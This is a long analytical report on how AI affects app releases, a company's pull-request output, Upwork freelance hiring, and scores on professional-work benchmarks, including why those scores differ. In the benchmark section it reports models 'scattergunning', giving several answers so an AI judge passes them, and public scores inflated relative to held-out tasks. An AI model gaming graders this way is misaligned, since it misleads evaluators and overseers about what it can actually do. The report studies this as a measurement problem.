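App store counts measure how much new software is released to the public. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped in early 2025 and partly reversed.

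Total use of new apps didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not find them, and the data can't show which. The stores also don't list software that companies build for their own staff, so a business could be benefiting a lot from AI-written code that doesn't appear in these data.

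### When only one stage gets faster

AI speeds up coding more than it speeds up releases, because other people still have to review, test and coordinate the work. Suppose a team of ten works 50 person-days a week. Each change takes three days to write, one to review and one to test, so the team releases ten changes a week, with six people writing, two reviewing and two testing. AI then cuts the writing time to one day per change.

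| Arrangement | Changes written per week | Changes released per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 |
| With AI, everyone keeps the same job | 30 | 10 |
| With AI, writers move to review and testing as needed | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| The same, with half the time spent on each review | 20 | 20 |

If nobody changes jobs, the team writes three times as much but releases no more, and 20 unreviewed changes pile up every week. Moving people between jobs raises output by two thirds. Doubling output also requires the team to review less carefully or find a faster way to do it. Even if writing took no time, two days of review and testing per change would limit the team to 25 changes a week.

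Demirer and colleagues describe the same effect with a formula:

*G*ₛ = [*θ*(*G*ₛ₋₁)^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

*G*ₛ is output at stage *s* as a multiple of its level before AI, and *θ* is how strongly a stage depends on what the previous stage supplies. The exponent *ρ* equals (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* measures how easily extra material from the previous stage can replace human work. The autocomplete results fit best when *θ* is 0.75 and *σ* is 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. A low *σ* means more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing.

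Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. After five further stages, the formula gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. It also gives 1.09 for an unlimited amount of code. By this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster typing alone could bring. Agents increased releases more because they also help with commits and pull requests.

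That conclusion assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, which is a strong simplification. In the example, reassigning people produced the gain. Two numbers fitted to five data points are also weak evidence for a model of how software gets made.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records for 802 developers. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

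To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time and could come from better models or automated reviewers, which are also AI, or from pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues therefore put AI's total effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two methods that compare developers only with people who hadn't yet started using AI give average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither clearly differs from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

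The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes. Some of that growth may come from wordier code, but the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total.

The company avoided the pile-up in the example largely by giving each pull request less human review. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

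The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, although the number of these reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times. This is reassuring but incomplete evidence about quality, because a team undoes a change only when someone notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues had no data on defects or service failures.

The setting was unusually favorable. The company put no limit on AI spending, and Claude Code alone cost $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. The company also had many new projects. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR measured in early 2025 among developers working on large, mature projects. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.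 They measured output in pull requests, not products or revenue.

### Fewer contracts in the most exposed categories

Freelance hiring is a more direct check on the Remote Labor Index because most of the index's projects began as paid freelance jobs. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022. Their data cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

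Siddiq and Zhang scored each freelancer's exposure based on the share of tasks in their field that a language model could help complete in half the time or less without losing quality. Translation scored highest, and audio production was among the least exposed. They then compared how contracts changed in more and less exposed fields after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Contracts in the most exposed category fell 7.0% relative to an unexposed category, and 9.6% in the last four quarters.

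These percentages apply to contracts plus one, because freelancers had no contracts in many quarters and the logarithm of zero is undefined. For someone with two contracts a quarter, the 7.0% means a drop of about 10%. But that figure is for a freelancer with the maximum exposure. The median freelancer's exposure was about a quarter of that, which implies a decline of around 2%.

This design removes the effect of anything that affected all freelancers equally, such as a weak economy, but not of changes that affected writers and translators more for other reasons, such as cuts to marketing budgets. The sample leaves out everyone who joined Upwork after 2022. If newcomers crowded into the exposed fields, established freelancers would have lost contracts even if clients hired just as often. Freelancers who closed their accounts are missing too, which probably makes the decline look smaller than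 it was.

Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied what clients look for. For each quarter, they trained a model to predict a freelancer's contracts from the person's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. In the most exposed fields, self-description, credentials and reputation together lost 7.8% of their importance relative to unexposed fields, while hourly rate gained 1.1%. Much of the 7.8% drop follows automatically from the fall in contracts, because the factors' contributions must add up to the predicted number of contracts. The rise for hourly rate is more informative, but it is small, and the rate's importance had already been shifting a little before ChatGPT.

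They attribute this to clients expecting AI to even out the quality of freelancers' work and so caring more about cost. An earlier study's results are consistent with this explanation. The highest-earning freelancers in exposed fields had the steepest drops in jobs and pay, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a summary from the study's publisher.

### OpenAI and Upwork's own comparison

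*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations but 1.3% of job posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Video and animation, which are much less common in ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

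Chin and colleagues sorted 63 kinds of work by whether they were relatively more common in ChatGPT or on Upwork. The results for 43 of them fit the idea that ChatGPT replaces freelancers, with work more common in ChatGPT losing share on Upwork and other work gaining it. The other 20 moved the opposite way. Both the initial comparison and the change in share are calculated by dividing by the same early-2023 Upwork figures. Random errors in those figures would tend to hide this pattern, so the arithmetic probably didn't create it. As the researchers acknowledge, the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

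They also found that AI-related projects had budgets 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. On hourly contracts for these projects, freelancers worked 41% more hours at almost the same rate, so the projects seem to be bigger rather than better paid per hour.

Three of the report's six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells a tool that clients can use instead of a freelancer, while Upwork earns money only if clients keep hiring freelancers. Both companies benefit from the report's message that AI is reorganizing freelance work and that people still have a large role in it. The report mostly gives each category's share of posts, which helps that message because a category's share can grow even as its number of posts falls.

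Upwork job posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, according to figures from the data firm Vollna cited in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms. Posts fell 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, posts fell 19.1% overall and 29.3% for entry-level work.

AI probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Translation is the field most exposed to AI in Siddiq and Zhang's data, yet it fell less than IT. In its third-quarter results, Upwork (2026) also described a shift toward "higher-value, more complex work and larger clients", which could reduce the number of small posts even without AI. But Huxiu reports that Upwork executives said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less.

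### How hiring can fall while agents fail most projects

In October 2025, agents completed only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard. The highest rate the Center for AI Safety now lists is 15.8%. But clients were hiring fewer freelancers in fields exposed to AI well before agents reached that rate.

These numbers differ partly because they cover different work. The index leaves out content writing, where job posts fell sharply. Video, one of the index's largest categories, gained share on Upwork. The two kinds of evidence agree fairly well where they overlap.

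The rest comes from a difference between replacing a professional's deliverable and removing the need to hire. To replace the deliverable, an agent has to produce something at least as good. To remove the need to hire, AI only has to leave the client better off without a freelancer. A client will skip the freelancer if

*V*ₐ − *C*ₐ > *V*ₕ − *P*

where *V*ₐ is what the AI version is worth to the client, *C*ₐ is its cost including the client's own time, *V*ₕ is what the freelancer's version is worth, and *P* is the freelancer's price.

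Suppose a shop owner can hire a professional for $200 to make a flyer worth $300 to the shop, a gain of $100. An AI version is worth only $150 but takes $20 worth of the owner's time, a gain of $130. The owner uses AI, even though the index's evaluators would mark that flyer as a failure. If the flyer were for a big campaign and both versions were worth ten times as much, the owner would gain $2,800 from hiring and $1,480 from AI, so they would hire a professional. This is one reason AI may replace small contracts first. The median project in the index cost $200, well within the range where Upwork's executives saw damage.

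Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* reports that 26% of clients expressed high trust in work delivered by AI alone, compared with 66% for freelancers who use AI. Freelancers would lose a lot of business if even half of that 26% stopped hiring, though Upwork presents the result as good news for them.

Clients can also do part of the work themselves. The index requires the agent to finish alone, whereas a client can fix a bad paragraph or ask for another version. A client can also make a draft with AI and pay someone to correct it, which may turn a ten-hour job into a three-hour one. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes this shift in translation, where freelancers increasingly edit machine output. Contract counts can understate the lost work because the smaller job still counts as one contract.

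Some jobs are never posted on a freelance platform. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that companies can let freelance contracts expire and stop posting new ones, with no severance or formal process. Ramp sells expense-management software, so it can see what its customers spend on both freelancers and AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) found that freelance marketplaces' share of those companies' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%.

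The starting point is a year before ChatGPT's release, so some of the decline may have happened before then, and the share can also fall because companies spend more on other things. Spending records also don't include jobs that companies decided against. Someone would have to ask clients whether they accepted a worse flyer, made a good one with AI or no longer needed one.

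## Why the studies give such different figures

In February 2026, the best scores on three tests of paid work were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved both the 30% and the 4%, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between those two scores. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham, who reviewed the three tests for Epoch, weren't surprised by the 4%, because the Index's projects take people much longer than the other tests' tasks and models are generally weaker with images and sound than with text. The tests also differ in how much information the agent gets, who grades the work and what counts as a pass.

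### Two more tests of professional work

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create tests and training data for AI developers. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days, exchanging emails and producing spreadsheets and slides. This produced 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that depend on those files. In one, the agent has to calculate a price-to-earnings ratio using a share price from one document and earnings from another.

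The tasks take a professional one to two hours on average, and 88% of them ask only for a written message. An AI judge checks each answer against about four requirements, and the agent passes only if the answer meets them all. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate in January 2026, at 24.0%. Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4% by October, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, though on a revised set of tasks.

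The other test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), uses projects that professionals had already finished, usually over days or weeks. Its 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields, and the agent works on a computer with the relevant professional software installed. A program grades most of the results against a hidden reference. In a machine-tool task, for example, it first checks whether the cutting tool would collide with anything, and gives no marks if it would. In June 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks.

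In September, OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. This isn't directly comparable with the 24.0% from three months earlier, because the 24.0% is a pass rate, the share of tasks with full marks, while the 59.3% is an average score that includes partial credit. OpenAI doesn't state this in its table, but Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard from one of the test's funders, lists GPT-6 Astra with a pass rate of 34.2% and an average score of 59.3%. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also match the leaderboard's average scores exactly.

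GPT-5.5's average score in June was 42.8%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The real rise was therefore about 10 points in the pass rate and about 17 points in the average score.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks, down from 152, and gives GPT-6 Astra a pass rate of 42.6%. The model's pass rates on the old and new versions are both consistent with 52 completed tasks, so its score rose eight points without it completing any more tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with 47.5%, which is not directly comparable with the 24.0% from June.

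### The studies side by side

| Study | Source of tasks | Instructions | Grader | What counts as success | Role of a person | Budget and attempts | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by professionals | Complete, with only the files needed | Professionals in the same job | At least as good as a professional's file | None | One attempt per run, three runs | 74.1%, GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
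| Remote Labor Index | Mostly finished freelance jobs | Complete, with only the files needed | Trained evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's work | None, though an AI critic reviews drafts | 24 hours and $50 to $150 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026; higher since |
| METR's maintainer review | Bug reports from open-source projects | The report and the code | Maintainers | Good enough to merge | None | One attempt | About 23%, or 33% corrected, five models, March 2026 |
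| Epoch's own tasks | Staff's regular work | A new employee's briefing | Epoch staff | Meets every requirement for staff work | None | One attempt | No model met the standard, November 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Written around simulated projects | Details spread over many files | AI judge | Meets every requirement | None | 250 steps, three runs | 82.4%, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professionals' finished projects | Complete, with input files | Mostly programs | Full marks | None | Five hours in the June tests | 47.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 |
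| METR's developer trial | Developers' own to-do lists | Developers know the project | Projects' usual reviewers | Less time than without AI | Does the work, with AI tools | No fixed limit | 4% to 18% less time, late 2025, unreliable |

### High averages and few finished tasks

An agent can meet nearly all the requirements in a test and still finish only a minority of the tasks. If a task has *n* requirements and the agent meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. With 20 requirements, each met 95% of the time, the completion rate is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising *p* to 99.5% would add only 4.5 percentage points to the average share of requirements met, but it would raise the completion rate to about 90%.

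Real mistakes aren't independent. An agent that misreads the brief may miss everything, while one with a poor sense of design may make one mistake in every task. The average score is 95% in all of these cases:

| How the agent misses requirements | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It misses exactly one in every task | 0% |
| It misses each one independently, 5% of the time | 36% |
| It meets 99% of them in nine tasks out of ten and 59% in the tenth | 74% |
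| It misses all 20 in one task out of 20 and none in the others | 95% |

At a given average score, an agent completes more tasks when its errors cluster in a few of them than when they are spread evenly. The average score sets only an upper limit on the completion rate. The leading agents in Epoch's October test could therefore meet 65% of the requirements without producing anything that Epoch would have accepted from an employee.

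In APEX-Agents, the missed requirements were strongly concentrated in the same tasks. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the requirements on average. If every task had four requirements and the agent missed each one independently, it would have passed 0.395⁴, or about 2%, of the tasks. Tasks with fewer requirements are easier to pass, but if the tasks were spread evenly from one to seven requirements, the pass rate would still be only 9%. The actual pass rate was 24.0%, so the agent tended to get a task either entirely right or mostly wrong.

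The pass mark also strongly affects the completion rate. If misses are independent, allowing one out of 20 would raise the rate from 36% to 74%.

### Same model, different conditions

The cleanest way to find out why scores differ is to change one condition and keep the rest the same, but few pairs of results come close to this.

GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The same model and scaffold passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that don't need a graphical desktop. Both tests use automated grading, so strict human graders can't explain the gap, and neither can 3D or video software, which these 105 tasks don't need. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the tasks in Agents' Last Exam being harder and taking much longer.

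Visual work probably explains part of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but agents can also score low on document work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 tax assignments in which agents search client records and look for problems the client may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass means meeting at least 95% of the rubric. It passes 75.5% on APEX-Agents. Both tests involve professional documents and many files, so "office work" is too broad a category to predict a score.

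No two results score document tasks and 3D or video tasks with the same grader and the same rule for what counts as success. Agents' Last Exam comes closest to a fair comparison between fields. With partial credit, two leading models averaged about 50% to 55% in business and law on that test, but less than 25% in education. Even the broadest tests leave out a lot of work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark in the comparison.

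Incomplete instructions lower scores, but the size of the effect is unclear. OpenAI's experiment with shortened GDPval prompts is the only one in this report that changed the instructions alone, and it used an earlier set of tasks. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) made sure that each task had one clearly correct answer and added any missing details to the emails and files. Scores rose overall, but the researchers also replaced the judge and cut the test to 240 tasks, so the clearer instructions may not explain the whole increase.

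The records show that models don't always look for information that is available to them. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had standing instructions that useful context might be in the workplace's messages, but they searched those messages in only about 15% of runs. Searching was linked to much higher pass rates on the same tasks.

Changing the grader can affect a score as much as changing the model. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times as high on the Remote Labor Index as human graders did. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

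AI judges do much better with narrow questions. On APEX-Agents, the judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 individual requirements. Checking whether a message contains the right number is much easier than judging whether a client would accept a 3D model. But an accurate judge can still apply a bad rule. By July 2026, some models had started giving several answers to questions with only one right answer, which Mercor calls scattergunning. The judge only checked whether the right answer was there, so giving several answers improved a model's chance of passing. A client wouldn't accept two valuations from a banker, one using the mean and one the median. When Mercor's new judge stopped accepting such answers, some older models' pass rates fell by more than 20%.

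The scaffold can make a large difference, though it usually doesn't. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, according to Snorkel AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on that benchmark with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. But on Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged only from 19.1% to 24.0% across five scaffolds. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold.

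Even scores on the same test may not be comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on APEX-Agents with different sets of tools. It warns against comparing its scores with those on the public leaderboard, which come from runs with maximum reasoning effort and a newer version of the software.

None of the studies in the table isolates the effect of a bigger budget, but Vidgen and colleagues measured how much extra attempts help. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of APEX-Agents tasks on a single attempt and 40.0% at least once in eight attempts. That is well below the 88% expected if every attempt at every task had an independent 23% chance of success. Over the eight attempts, the model always solved 11% of the tasks, sometimes solved 29%, and never solved the other 60%. This supports the earlier doubt about GDPval's estimate for unlimited attempts, since trying again often doesn't help.

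Letting a person correct the work might change the results most, but there is no good pair of studies to test this. Epoch AI notes that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the agent a single prompt and grade what it returns. Anson Ho's article is the closest to a before-and-after comparison, and forty comments were not enough to fix it. METR's finding is more encouraging, since it estimated that patches that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of repairs. A proper test would grade the same work before and after a fixed amount of editing, and count the editor's time.

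### What the gap could mean

One explanation is that agents lack abilities that paid work requires and benchmarks rarely test. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the main problem was a lack of specialist knowledge. About a third of the public tasks were designed for graphical software, but agents mostly wrote scripts instead of using it. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own token limit also looks like a failure of judgment.

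Many failures seem to be lapses. GPT-5.2 solved 29% of the APEX-Agents tasks on some attempts but not others, so it had the knowledge for those tasks but used it unreliably. Better checking might fix those failures without a more knowledgeable model. But it wouldn't obviously help with the 60% of tasks that the model never solved, so missing abilities probably explain a large part of the gap on that test.

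Another explanation is that developers train models for work that is easy to grade. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where developers pursue high scores while the underlying abilities lag behind. Mercor has extended two public coding benchmarks with held-out tasks, which developers shouldn't have seen. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the public version of Terminal-Bench and 47.5% on Mercor's. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.9% on the public version of SWE-bench Verified and 78.7% on Mercor's.

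Claude Opus 4.8 beat Grok 4.5 by 88.5% to 81.7% on the public SWE-bench tasks but lost by 63.3% to 70.7% on Mercor's held-out ones. This suggests that some models' public scores are more inflated than others'. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, though difficulty alone wouldn't easily explain the change in ranking. Mercor sells private data, so it benefits if people distrust public benchmarks. Training on checkable work can also make a model better at that work, in which case the benchmark score is accurate but the model may not perform as well on other work.

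Tests on real work are partly unfair to agents, but this explains only a limited share of their failures. The maintainers in METR's study also rejected about a third of human patches, and agents can't ask the questions a new employee would ask. If evaluators on the Remote Labor Index would reject a second freelancer's work as often as the maintainers rejected human patches, METR's correction would raise Fable 5's result from 15.8% to about 23%.

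Vidgen and colleagues also had experts who hadn't written the APEX-Agents tasks do 96 of them from scratch. They found minor problems with the instructions, grading or task data in 10% of those tasks, far fewer than the 76% that the best agent failed.

The most optimistic explanation is that scores on real work follow benchmark scores after a delay. The best pass rate on APEX-Agents rose from 24.0% to 82.4% in about nine months, and the best rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold over a similar period. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task because AI could usually do it.

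All of these tests changed, however. The Index's agents got better scaffolds, and Mercor rewrote its tasks. The rise from 24.0% to 34.2% on the original version of Agents' Last Exam is better evidence because the tasks and success rule stayed the same. It shows real progress over three months, but much less than comparing June's pass rate with September's average score would suggest.

Low scores on new tests are also weak evidence that the gap is permanent. Test writers often look for tasks that current models fail. Mercor's professionals, for example, tried their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro while writing them, and could make them harder in response. Scores on a test built this way will start low however good the models are. Measuring the delay properly would require giving successive models the same jobs for several years, with the same graders and scaffold.
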